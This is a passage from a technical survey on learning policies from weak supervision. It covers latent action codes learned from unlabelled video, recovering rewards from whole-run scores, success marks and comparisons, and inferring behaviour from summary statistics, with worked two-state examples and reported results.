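- The regions of any two actions overlap.

With unlimited data, every best solution then recovers the actions up to relabelling. A perfect solution exists, so both the error and the uncertainty are zero at the optimum. For a given action, the probability of each code is therefore 0 or 1 in every frame. This probability must also vary continuously, so it can't jump between 0 and 1, and each action keeps the same code throughout its region. Where the regions of two actions overlap, the actions lead to different next frames, so the forward model can predict both only if their codes differ.

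The two-state world violates the third assumption because its states are isolated points. This is why the meaning of B could change from one state to the other.

The proof also suggests why discrete codes work well in practice. There are too few of them to represent every possible image, and their meaning can't change gradually. A continuous code for "left" could drift slightly from frame to frame until it equalled the code for "right" somewhere else. However, Lachapelle suspects that ordinary vector quantisation can still produce sudden jumps in meaning, because it lacks the continuity the theorem requires.

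A deterministic demonstrator causes a different problem. With the strict demonstrator, the next frame always shows state 2. The forward model can predict this without any code, so the inverse model can give every step the same code. The most consistent demonstrators may therefore be the hardest to learn latent actions from.

### Using differences between demonstrators

When outcomes are random, video of a single demonstrator isn't enough to determine whether an outcome came from the demonstrator's choice or from chance. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a television that keeps changing channel. It may be faulty, or someone out of shot may have the remote control. But if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and the viewers can affect the television only through their actions,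 the difference must come from their choices.

Schur assumes that each recording identifies its demonstrator, that all demonstrators face the same dynamics, and that the number of actions, k, is known. For any one state, the probabilities then satisfy

P = TΠ.

Each column of P gives one demonstrator's observed next-state probabilities. Each column of T gives the next-state probabilities for one action, and each column of Π gives one demonstrator's probability of taking each action. Only P is observed, and many pairs of T and Π can have P as their product. Schur picks the pair that minimises det(TᵀT), the squared volume spanned by the columns of T. This makes the effects of the actions no more extreme than needed to explain P.

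Suppose again that half of all moves in the two-state world fail, but that the learner doesn't know this. Four demonstrators have these records in state 1:

| Demonstrator | True probability of trying to move | Observed probability of reaching state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0.5 |
| Original | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sluggish | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 |

With two actions and two states, the method minimises the squared difference between the actions' probabilities of leading to state 2. The smallest interval that contains all four records runs from 0 to 0.5, so the method gives one action a probability of 0 and the other 0.5, which is correct. Dividing each record by 0.5 gives the demonstrators' policies.

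With only the original and sluggish demonstrators, the smallest gap runs from 0.2 to 0.4. Applying the method would then lead to the wrong conclusion that each demonstrator always takes the same action.

Schur proved that the method recovers both T and Π, up to relabelling, if P has rank k and the policies are *sufficiently scattered*. The second condition is strict because it implies that, for every action, at least one demonstrator never takes it in that state. If the only actions are moving and staying, one demonstrator must always move and another must always stay. Entropy-regularised demonstrators give every action some probability, so a group of only such demonstrators never meets the condition exactly.

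The same label could still refer to different actions in different states. If the states form a connected space and the effects of actions vary continuously across it, a single relabelling applies everywhere, and a few labelled actions are enough to identify it. The two-state world would need a label in each state. The method cannot distinguish actions with identical effects. It also fails if the demonstrators differ in more than their choices. If one driver has better tyres than another, it will attribute the effect of the tyres to a difference in driving.

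### When the scene changes for other reasons

In most real video, the camera shakes, the light changes and other people walk past. These changes are *exogenous*, meaning the agent's actions don't cause them. LAPO's forward model has to predict them too.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied a version simple enough to solve exactly. The next observation is o′ = o + q + ε, where q is the effect of the action and ε is exogenous change. Both models are linear:

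z = Co + Do′ and ô′ = Ao + Bz,

where ô′ is the predicted observation and A, B, C and D are matrices that the models learn. If q and ε are uncorrelated with o, the smallest achievable error for given B and D is

E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖².

Because z is small, BD can preserve only a few directions of change. Minimising the error is then the same as *principal component analysis*, a standard method that keeps the directions with the greatest variance. Suppose a robot arm causes changes with variance 1 and a passer-by causes independent changes with variance 4. If the code is a single number, training will make it record the passer-by, because that leaves an error of 1 instead of the 4 left by recording the arm.

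Simulations with eight-dimensional actions gave consistent results. The code captured the actions first when the exogenous changes were half as large as the actions' effects. When the exogenous changes were twice as large, the code captured them first, and no code size excluded them. Sensor noise did little harm because it spreads evenly over all directions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the code misses whatever part of the action the forward model can predict from the current frame, so they recommend video of more random, exploratory behaviour. This conflicts with the usual aim of collecting skilled demonstrations, since skilled behaviour tends to be predictable. Labels help more directly, even in small numbers. When the code was also trained to predict the true action on the 1% of steps that had labels, it captured the actions despite strong exogenous change.

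Neural networks have the same problem. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained LAPO on four simulated walking, running and hopping tasks with moving backgrounds, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. LAPO did worse than cloning the few trajectories that had labels.

They next removed quantisation from LAPO, enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, compared frames up to ten steps apart, and predicted a compressed description of the next frame instead of its pixels. The codes' score on a linear test of how well they predicted the true actions improved eightfold, but the policy's performance only doubled and was still just slightly better than cloning the labelled trajectories.

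The main gain came from using action labels while learning the codes, not only when training the decoder. Labels were available for up to 128 of the 5,000 trajectories per task, about 2.5%. Using them earlier required no extra labels and raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to 0.44 of the score from cloning the fully labelled data.

Quantisation made the codes worse even on clean video. This does not contradict Lachapelle's case for discrete codes, because the theorem covers only discrete actions and the actions in these tasks were continuous. With a distracting background, a tight bottleneck can also lead the codes to capture the background rather than the action, as in the example of the passer-by.

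Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, traced the failure to the training objective. The forward model has to predict the whole next frame, including the background, and it can get information about new background changes only from the code. They proved for linear models that when the background varies enough, every code that minimises the prediction error contains information about the next background.

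Lee and colleagues tested this on LAPA, a larger system that Ye, Jang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* to train robot models without robot action labels. They used pairs of videos that showed the same motion with different robot bodies. They computed a code from the current frame of one video and the next frame of the other, then gave the forward model the code and the original current frame. The predicted frame looked like the other robot, whereas a code that described only the motion would have produced the original one. Compared with normal prediction, image quality fell by 7.3 decibels when measured against the original robot's next frame, but by only 1.9 decibels when measured against the other robot's.

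The analysis also explains why several known remedies work. One is to replace raw pixels with features that respond less to the background, taken from an image network such as DINOv2. Another is to compute the code from one view of a motion and use it to predict the next frame in another view, so that only changes common to both views are useful. A third is to train the code to predict something the background barely affects, such as the true action or *optical flow*, an estimate of how each part of the image moves.

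On real robot video, Lee and colleagues measured the error in predicting the arm's movement from the codes, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing the average. Training the codes to predict actions reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.12, while using DINOv2 reduced it to 0.32 and using paired views reduced it to 0.36. Control improved less. On a simulated running task with distractions, the normalised score rose from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

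### Acting on the codes

A policy that clones codes can't do better than its demonstrator, so researchers have tried to choose better codes by reinforcement learning on recorded data. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) took codes from one state of a simulated robot task and searched for actions that would produce the same codes in other states. In 73% of cases, they found no action that came close enough. Choosing a code only for its high estimated value is therefore risky, because the robot may not be able to make the change that the code represents.

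LAPIS favours valuable codes among those recorded in similar situations. An improvement measured in codes provably carries over to real actions if the decoder is ideal, outcomes involve no chance, the policy uses only recorded pairs of states and codes, and each pair leads to one next state. The best policy over codes is also the best available real policy if rewards depend only on the states before and after each step. Otherwise, actions with different rewards can share a code. Moving and riding would do so, for example, and the policy couldn't choose the one with the higher reward.

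With action labels for 5% of the data, LAPIS had the highest success rate among code-based methods on all five visual manipulation tasks tested. It remained effective with labels for 1%.

Human video is also harder to learn from because a robot's body differs from a person's. Nikulin and colleagues learned codes from three simulated bodies and transferred them to a fourth, but this worked no better than behavioural cloning from scratch on the fourth body's labelled data, even when they used labels early.

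In *GeoLAM*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a better result with much more video. They learned continuous codes from 19,860 hours of human video with no action labels. During training, the codes also had to predict a separate vision model's estimates of 3D motion and changes in surface orientation. This requirement, which is similar to the optical-flow remedy, reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.29 when the codes were used to predict robot controls.

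They then trained a robot arm to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate, using 100 demonstrations with action labels. The policy started from an existing video-generation model and learned to predict codes and robot actions together. In familiar scenes, it succeeded in 95% of trials, the same as Fast-WAM, a similar system without the codes. With new bowls or changed backgrounds, it succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 65% for Fast-WAM.

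The human video therefore seems to have made the robot less sensitive to changes in the scene, but it didn't replace the labelled demonstrations. The evidence for the gain is weak. Each method had 20 trials per setting, so the difference is 18 successes versus 13. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. On two simulated benchmarks, GeoLAM's average lead over Fast-WAM was less than one percentage point.

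## One score or comparison for a whole trajectory

Some records show every step of a run but contain only one judgement of it, such as whether a robot folded the clothes. An *outcome label* is a single score, success mark or comparison for a whole trajectory, while a *process label* scores each step. Outcome labels are easier to collect. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that a person asked to score every action of a self-driving car may refuse, and that users who must keep rating an interface may lose patience and rate it lower. Scored runs needn't come from a skilled demonstrator, because the learner can still learn from a bad run if its score is accurate. But the learner has to work out which steps affected the score.

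### Recovering step rewards from totals

Efroni and colleagues study scores that are the sum of the step rewards plus noise. The learner sees the run, so it can count how often each state-action pair occurs. If n(s,a) is that count,

total = Σ n(s,a) r(s,a) + noise.

Each run adds one linear equation in the unknown rewards. *Least squares* picks the rewards that minimize the squared differences between predicted and recorded totals, with a small penalty on large rewards to keep the answer unique when data are scarce. The learner needs to see the trajectories as well as the totals, because it gets the counts from the trajectories.

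In the two-state world, suppose each step in state 2 adds 1 to a run's total and each move subtracts 0.5. The learner doesn't know these values, but it has noise-free totals for four three-step runs from state 1.

| Run | Rewards in the total | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay, stay | 3 r(1, stay) | 0 |
| Stay, stay, move | 2 r(1, stay) + r(1, move) | −0.5 |
| Stay, move, stay | r(1, stay) + r(1, move) + r(2, stay) | 0.5 |
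| Stay, move, move | r(1, stay) + r(1, move) + r(2, move) | 0 |

The first run shows that staying in state 1 is worth 0. The second then gives −0.5 for moving from state 1, the third gives 1 for staying in state 2, and the fourth gives 0.5 for moving from state 2. The four totals determine all four rewards because they give four independent equations. The strict demonstrator would always produce "move, stay, stay", so its runs give only one equation, r(1, move) + 2 r(2, stay) = 1.5, no matter how many are collected.

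The learner in Efroni and colleagues' paper gathers its own runs, so it can look for informative ones. One of their algorithms randomly draws a reward function that is plausible given the data, follows the best policy for it, and updates the estimate. With S states, A actions, H steps per run and unknown dynamics, the total return lost over K runs is at most about S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, so the average loss per run shrinks as 1/√K. The regression uses visit counts from actual runs, so errors in the learner's model of the dynamics don't distort the reward estimates.

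A learner can also improve its policy without estimating step rewards. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy in the direction

E[ (Σ ∇ log π(aₕ|sₕ)) × total ],

which makes all the actions in a high-scoring run more probable, including the bad ones, and relies on many runs to average out the mistakes. GRPO, the algorithm that trains RARO's policy, belongs to this family. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of runs can grow exponentially with H when the learner is unlikely to find good behaviour by chance.

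Using one total instead of many step labels can lose surprisingly little information. Suppose an agent stays in state 2 for 100 steps, and each step's reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total is 100 times the true reward, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of the reward with a standard error of 0.1, the same as averaging 100 step labels.

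Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a more general setting in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. They divide each run into m equal segments and give the learner one label per segment. When each label is the sum of the segment's rewards, the dynamics are known and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the return lost over K runs is on the order of d√(HK), regardless of m.

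### Success marks

Marking a run only as a success or failure gives a learner less information than reporting its total reward. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a run succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is a weighted sum of the run's features. It proves that a learner can still find a good policy, with a cumulative loss that grows as the square root of the number of runs.

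However, the best policy may need memory. The probability curve is steepest at x = 0 and flattens on both sides, so an agent that is far behind gains by gambling, while one that is well ahead should play safe. The current state may not show whether the agent is ahead or behind.

The flat parts of the curve also make long runs hard to learn from. At x = 10 the run succeeds with probability 0.99995, and at x = 11 with probability 0.99998, so the marks barely distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues found that dividing the run into segments helps greatly here. If r is the largest possible step reward, the loss with success marks contains the factor

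√m × exp(Hr/2m),

and their lower bound contains the same factor. With H = 20 and r = 1, it falls from about 22,000 for one mark per run to about 17 for five marks.

### Comparisons and rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to score either. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that a judge prefers run A to run B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b(R_A − R_B))),

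where R_A and R_B are the totals and the scale, b, describes how consistently the judge picks the better run. The logarithm of the odds is b times the difference between the totals, so a known scale lets the learner calculate the difference from the share of judgements that favour A.

Suppose b = 1 and many judges compare the four runs in the table. They prefer the third run to the second 73% of the time, so staying in state 2 is worth 1 more than staying in state 1. They prefer the first run to the second 62% of the time, so staying in state 1 is worth 0.5 more than moving from it. They also prefer the third run to the fourth 62% of the time, so staying in state 2 is also worth 0.5 more than moving from it.

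These three comparisons determine the four rewards up to a constant. Adding 5 to every reward would add 15 to every run's total and leave all the comparisons unchanged. The constant doesn't affect the best policy if all runs have the same length. If the agent could end a run early, a large positive constant would make longer runs better.

The learner can infer the sizes of the differences between the runs because the judges are inconsistent. If the judges always preferred the better run, the learner could recover only the order of the four runs. If b is unknown, the learner can recover the differences only up to a common scale factor.

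A learner can also use rankings to surpass its demonstrators, as Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019. Their method fits a reward to ranked demonstrations, then looks for the best policy under that reward. In the two-state world, suppose one demonstrator spends 60 of 100 steps in state 2, another spends 80, and a judge prefers the second. A reward that depends only on the state must then be higher in state 2, so the best policy stays there for all 100 steps. With behavioural cloning, the target would be 80 steps at most. The risk is that the ranking gives no information about behaviour beyond the demonstrations. A judge who thought 85 steps was ideal would have ranked these two runs in the same order.

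### How much the missing step labels matter

Companies and researchers have spent heavily on process labels, partly because they seemed better in theory. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) showed that learning from outcome labels needs at most polynomially more data than learning from process labels, provided the recorded runs cover the relevant states and actions. They convert a fixed set of scored runs as follows.

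1. Split the runs into two halves.
2. Fit step rewards to the totals in the first half by least squares.
3. Use the fitted rewards to label every step in the second half.
4. Pass the result to any algorithm that learns from process labels.

The fitted rewards predict the totals of runs like the recorded ones, but the learner needs to judge policies that behave differently. The older bound on the resulting error uses *trajectory coverage*, the largest ratio of a whole run's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced the data. *State-action coverage*, C, is the largest such ratio for a single state and action at a single step. Lower values are better for both.

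Trajectory coverage can be far larger than state-action coverage. Suppose 20-step runs of a random policy in the two-state world, starting from state 1, are used to evaluate the strict policy. The strict policy always produces the same run, which the random policy produces with probability 1/2²⁰, so the trajectory coverage is about a million. At each step after the first, the strict policy is always in state 2 and chooses to stay, while the random policy does this with probability 1/4, so the state-action coverage is 4.

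Jia and colleagues proved that state-action coverage is enough. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the learner has n scored runs, and the true reward is one of B_r candidates, then the fitted reward misjudges the return of a policy by at most about

H^(3/2) √(C log B_r / n).

This is surprising because the fitted rewards could be too high early in a run and too low later, and the total would still be correct. But what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the run reached it, so the recorded runs combine different ways of reaching the same state with the same continuations. If two ways of reaching the state had different errors, no continuation could cancel both, and some totals would be wrong. Every way of reaching it must therefore have nearly the same error, and every continuation must cancel that error. A new policy that passes through the same states then also has a correct total, even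 if no recorded run followed its whole path.

The result has two limits. First, the conversion fixes the reward before the learner chooses a policy, so the data must cover every policy the learner might choose. Second, state-action coverage can be as bad as trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues note that this happens when a language model writes one token at a time and the state is all the text so far. Each state then has only one possible history, so the theorem is of little help with long pieces of reasoning unless the learner can use a more compact description of the state.

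### Turning outcomes into step labels

A learner that can restart a task from any step can make its own process labels. It takes an action, follows a fixed policy to the end several times, and averages the scores. This average estimates the action's *Q-value*. The action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the policy's average score when starting from the same state. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any fixed policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, but using Q-values as step rewards can change it.

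For example, suppose the first step offers two actions. Action A earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while action B earns nothing immediately and 0.6 on the next step. A is better, but its Q-values over the two steps add up to 1, while B's add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 because the later reward counts twice. If the fixed policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, their advantages are 0.2 and −0.2, and the advantages on the second step are zero, so adding up advantages ranks A higher.

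### Exploring with outcome labels

Jia and colleagues' conversion starts from a fixed data set. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that has to gather its own runs. Their algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and predict a high return. It then follows the resulting policy for the first part of a run and a fixed reference policy for the rest, and repeats this for every possible switching point.

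Choosing the two functions together is important. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a learner fits the reward first and then uses that estimate to explore. If the estimate is wrong, the learner can get stuck in a part of the environment where it never sees the data that would correct the error.

For totals between 0 and 1, the joint method needs about

C_cov d H³ / ε²

runs to come within ε of the best return. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. The *coverability*, C_cov, is the state-action coverage that the best possible data set would give for all the policies under consideration. The bound is about H times the one for a comparable algorithm with process labels. It also assumes that the candidates include the true reward and value functions, and that a further set of functions can represent the result of each one-step value update.

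Process labels have a much larger advantage in some problems. Chen and colleagues constructed a set of two-step tasks with known dynamics, whose rewards depend on d unknown parameters. A learner needs about d²/ε² runs with process labels, but with outcome labels the number needed to come within 0.1 of the best return grows exponentially with d. The proof shows that learning these tasks from outcome labels is as hard as a known problem in which the learner must find a hidden direction in d-dimensional space and the reward is flat except near that direction.

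This doesn't contradict the first bound, because C_cov can be exponentially large. Totals are nearly as good as step labels when a small number of state-action distributions covers everything the learner might do. But if the learner relies on a simple reward formula to avoid trying most actions, totals can hide the structure it needs to do so.

### OPAC: learning from a fixed set of scored runs

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, return to fixed data sets and remove the requirement that the data cover every policy. Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), has a *critic*, f, that estimates the value of each action, and an *actor*, the policy π. OPAC starts with a policy that chooses actions at random, then repeats two steps K times.

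1. **Evaluate the policy pessimistically.** OPAC chooses a critic f and step rewards r together to minimise

   M(f) + λ B(f, r) + λ T(r).

M is the critic's value for the current policy's actions minus its value for the recorded actions, summed over the steps of a run. B measures how far f(s,a) is from the step reward plus the critic's value for the next state, after subtracting an estimate of the part due to chance. T is the average squared difference between a run's score and the sum of its fitted rewards. The weight λ determines how closely f and r have to fit the data.

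2. **Improve the policy.** OPAC multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f(s,a)/η) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number η controls the size of the change.

At the end, OPAC keeps all K policies and picks one at random for each run.

Minimising M makes the current policy look as bad as the data allow, relative to the recorded behaviour. MobILE and MB-AIL do the opposite because they can test an overoptimistic guess and correct it. OPAC can't collect more data, so it uses pessimism to avoid favouring actions that look good only because there is little data on them. With this pessimism, the data need to cover only the best policy, not every policy the algorithm might evaluate.

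Ren and Xie let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so a total can be as large as H. Leaving out logarithmic factors, OPAC comes within ε of the best return with about

H⁴ C / ε²

runs, where C is the state-action coverage of the best policy. On the same scale, Jia and colleagues' bound for estimating the reward corresponds to H⁵ C / ε². OPAC's guarantee assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that the set of critics can represent both the true values and the result of updating any critic under any candidate reward.

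No algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. Ren and Xie show this with a chain of H states in which both actions lead to the next state. At each state, one action is worth (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the recording policy chooses at random. Each run is scored either H or 0, with the probability of H equal to the run's true total divided by H. The score is therefore correct on average, but switching one action from worse to better raises the probability of H by only Δ/H.

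A rough calculation gives the rate. Detecting a change of Δ/H in a probability takes on the order of H²/Δ² runs. A learner that can't tell the actions apart loses about HΔ/2, so a permitted loss of ε corresponds to a Δ on the order of ε/H. Substituting this for Δ gives on the order of H⁴/ε² runs. The constant in the formal proof is tiny, so the theorem shows how the number of runs grows but isn't useful for calculating how many a project needs.

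Earlier work had proved a lower bound of H³/ε² for process labels. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one number. How many runs are needed also depends on the noise in that number. If each step added independent noise of a fixed size, the total's standard deviation would grow as √H, while the all-or-nothing score's grows as H. The same rough calculation for this chain would then give H³/ε² runs with totals and H²/ε² with process labels. Totals would still require H times as many runs as process labels on this chain, but that requirement would be no higher than the general lower bound for process labels.

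Replacing T with the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model lets OPAC learn from comparisons too. Ren and Xie describe the amount of data needed as the same up to constants that depend on the model, but those constants can be huge. The bound on the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α, where α depends on the scale b and on H. With b = 1 and H = 20, 1/α is about 970 million, because judges almost never disagree about runs with very different totals. Even at the most favourable scale, 1/α is about 4.6H², or 1,800 for H = 20. Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of possible totals, and they regard this growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

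### When every step has to succeed

In a proof or a long calculation, one mistake can make the result wrong. The trajectory's label is then the product of the step successes, which is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie proved that learning from such labels can require exponentially many runs, even though the objective is just to maximise the probability of a positive label.

Their example uses the same chain and the same random recording policy. At each of the H states, one action is right and the other is wrong, so exactly one of the 2^H possible action sequences earns a positive label. Any other run earns 0, whether it contains one mistake or twenty, and rules out only a single sequence. For any learner with n runs, there is a version of the task in which the expected loss is at least

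¼ (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

The best possible return is 1. For this guaranteed loss to fall below 1/8, n × 2^(1−H) must exceed ½, so n must exceed 2^(H−2). With H = 20, the threshold is 2¹⁸, or 262,144 runs. Even this is optimistic, because that many random runs have only a 22% chance of including the right sequence, and a 50% chance requires about 727,000 runs.

Other labels make the same task easy. A single run is enough with process labels, because each mark shows whether the action taken was right, and so which action is right. If each run is instead labeled with the exact number of successful steps, 20 suitably varied runs are enough, because each count gives a linear equation, as in the two-state example.

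The state-action coverage is only 2 in this chain, so good coverage doesn't prevent the number of runs needed from growing exponentially. Jia and colleagues' positive result depends on the label being a sum, in which a step's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the run. The label here is a product, so a step affects it only if all the other steps succeed, which happens once in 2¹⁹ runs.

Ren and Xie define two coefficients for deciding which other scoring rules allow efficient learning. The first compares differences in step rewards with the resulting differences in the labels, and the second compares them with the resulting differences in the critic's one-step targets. A version of OPAC needs only polynomially many runs if both coefficients are moderate and the scoring rule meets some further conditions. For the product rule on this chain, the first coefficient is at least H × 2^(H−1),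 or about 10 million for H = 20. It can be infinite when the label is just the highest step reward. If the last step always has the highest reward, every run gets the same label regardless of its earlier rewards.

The exponential barrier matters most when the records come from unskilled behaviour, and competent demonstrations can largely remove it. If the recording policy chose the right action 90% of the time instead of 50%, about 12% of the 20-step runs would succeed. One success would reveal the whole correct sequence, so a learner would need about eight runs on average. State-action coverage improves only from 2 to 1.11, but trajectory coverage improves from about a million to about 8.

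Labelling parts of the run also helps. Suppose the 20 steps form four segments of five, and each segment has its own all-or-nothing label. A random run gets any given segment right with probability 1/32, so 100 random runs have an 84% chance of revealing the right actions for all four segments.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers where to put such checkpoints when later steps gradually obscure the effects of earlier ones. A factory may polish or mix products until good and bad early work look much alike. If each later step preserves at most a fraction q of the signal, the initial signal strength is v and there are n runs, then final results can reveal the effect of a step up to about

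log(nv) / log(1/q)

steps before the end. With 10,000 test wafers, a signal strength of 0.2 and q = 0.85, this limit is 47 steps, so a 50-stage semiconductor process needs at least one intermediate check. With q = 0.9, the limit rises to 72 steps, and final tests are enough. Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' result doesn't apply to this setting, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the horizon.

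Running several continuations from the same point is of limited help. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than ten independent ones. Checkpoints help more because each one gives a signal about the steps just before it. If every step obscures the signal equally, even spacing gives the best signal for the step that is hardest to evaluate. Otherwise, each checkpoint should come as late as the remaining signal allows, which puts more checkpoints where the signal fades fastest.

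The learner must also combine step labels in a way that suits the task. Emadi gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. The labels add up to an average of 99 out of 100, but all 100 steps are right in only 37% of runs. A policy trained on the sum can therefore score well while most of its finished work is wrong. Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards the product of the labels as the policy improves.

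## Summaries and population counts without trajectories

Scores and comparisons are easiest to use when the learner knows which steps they refer to, but many records omit the steps entirely. A website may log how long a visitor took to find a page but not where the visitor looked, and a population count does not track individuals. Researchers often have nothing more detailed because of storage costs and privacy rules. The learner then has to infer which unrecorded behaviour could have produced the record.

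### Inferring a reward from one summary per run

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, give the example of a commuter who chooses among routes with different scenery. An observer knows how long each journey took and wants to infer which scenery the commuter prefers. A *summary function* turns each complete path ξ into what the observer sees, here the duration. The function may involve chance, but the observer has to know how it works.

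Let θ stand for the unknown quantities, such as reward weights, and suppose that the demonstrator follows the optimal policy for θ. The probability of the recorded summaries is then

L(θ) = Π over runs { Σ over paths ξ of P(summary | ξ) P(ξ | θ) }.

The sum covers every path the demonstrator might have taken. Bayes' rule combines L(θ) with any earlier beliefs about θ to give a *posterior*, the probability of each value of θ given the data.

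The same sum over hidden paths works for any policy, and the two-state world shows what it can recover. Suppose the demonstrator starts in state 1 and takes two steps, and the observer records only how many of those steps end in state 2. As before, p and q are the probabilities of moving from state 1 and from state 2.

| Steps ending in state 2 | Hidden paths | Probability | Original demonstrator |
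|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | (1 − p)² | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 1 | (1 − p)p + pq | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | p(1 − q) | 0.64 |

With unlimited runs, the first row gives p = 0.8, and the third row then gives q = 0.2. The average count, 1.6, would not be enough to determine p and q, because a demonstrator with p = 0.69 and q = 0 has the same average. One summary per run can therefore determine a policy that feature expectations leave undetermined.

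Summing over every path is impractical for long runs, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also propose two approximations. The Monte Carlo version computes the optimal policy for a candidate θ, simulates a sample of paths and averages P(summary | ξ) over them. The factor P(ξ | θ) drops out because more likely paths already appear more often in the sample. For the original demonstrator, about 40 of 1,000 simulated runs would never reach state 2, which gives an estimate close to 0.04 for the first row. If no simulated path matches a recorded summary, the estimate is zero, so an unlucky sample can rule out a good candidate. Adding a small constant to the estimate prevents this.

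The other version, *approximate Bayesian computation*, doesn't need a formula for P(summary | ξ). It summarises the simulated paths, measures how far these summaries are from the recorded ones, and estimates the probability that this distance falls below a threshold. Both versions solve a planning problem for every candidate θ. To keep the number of candidates small, a statistical model predicts which values are worth trying next.

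In the first experiment, a simulated agent started at the edge of a square grid and walked to the centre. The observer saw only the starting cell and the number of steps, and had to infer the agent's penalties for two or three kinds of terrain. Even on grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells, the researchers had to drop runs longer than 12 steps to make the exact calculation feasible. Over 30 trials, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the exact method and the approximations, and all the methods beat random guessing. The approximations also recovered the penalties on larger grids. In one example, the data narrowed down the ratio of two penalties well but left their overall scale uncertain, and a single best estimate would have hidden that uncertainty.

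The second experiment used records of real people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. The observer knew how long each search took and whether the item was there. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fitted a model of eye and mouse movements with three unknowns. The most probable values were 260 milliseconds for each eye fixation, 50 milliseconds to select an item with the mouse, and an 80% chance of remembering the menu's layout. The last two estimates were less certain. Longer fixations and better memory have opposite effects on search time, so the data can't fully separate them.

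The fitted model predicted an average search time of 980 milliseconds when the item was present, compared with 970 in the data, and 430 when it was absent, compared with 470. The model was fitted to these times but not to the number of eye movements, which it predicted less accurately. It predicted 3.1 eye movements per search when the item was present, compared with 2.2 in the data, and 1.4 when it was absent, compared with 1.9. Eye-tracking is often inaccurate on small menus, which may explain part of the gap, but a model can also reproduce a summary while getting the hidden behaviour wrong. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski give no general rule for which summaries are informative enough, and leave the judgement to expert knowledge and experiment.

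### Imitating end-of-run statistics

Solving a planning problem for every candidate is too slow for a complex video game. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) avoids this by training a critic and a policy together, as GAIL does. The critic takes as input a list of *metrics* from the end of a run, such as the number of shots fired, instead of states or actions. It learns to distinguish the players' lists from the agent's.

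Let x be the metrics of a run, f(x) the output of a neural network, and g(x) an estimate of how often the agent itself produces metrics like x. In their method, AILAD, the critic's probability that x came from a player is

D = exp f(x) / (exp f(x) + g(x)),

and the agent's reward for the run is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(x) − log g(x). The second term favours results that the agent seldom produces, so it discourages the agent from settling on one style of play. The policy also receives a fresh list of random numbers at the start of each run, which lets it vary its style.

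AILAD updates the agent's policy throughout training and occasionally updates the critic by a single learning step, so it never has to find the best policy for a temporary reward. It can also store old runs and rescore them with the latest critic, because the metrics take up little space.

The researchers tested AILAD on a turn-based tactical game with 1,258 possible actions, in which three heroes fight a group of enemies for up to ten turns. Twenty-five people each played ten levels. The researchers discarded the first level as a tutorial and kept the last for testing. The other eight gave 200 lists of seven metrics for training. They compared AILAD with CARMI, which rewards an agent for coming close to a target list and gives every metric equal weight. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match to the players, the average distance on the training levels was 0.25 for AILAD and 0.33 for CARMI.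 On the test level, it was 0.52 for AILAD and 0.59 for CARMI. When the researchers froze AILAD's critic after its initial training, AILAD's distance on the training levels rose to 0.43.

Matching the metrics did not make the agent as good as the players. The players won 89% of games on the training levels, compared with 66% for AILAD and 20% for CARMI. On the new level, the figures were 91%, 56% and 7%. AILAD's heroes also lost much more health than the players'. Neither winning nor health was among the seven metrics, and Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues accept that their method guarantees little about behaviour the metrics don't capture. That may be tolerable for its intended use, predicting play-test statistics for game designers.

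### Total rewards from hidden runs

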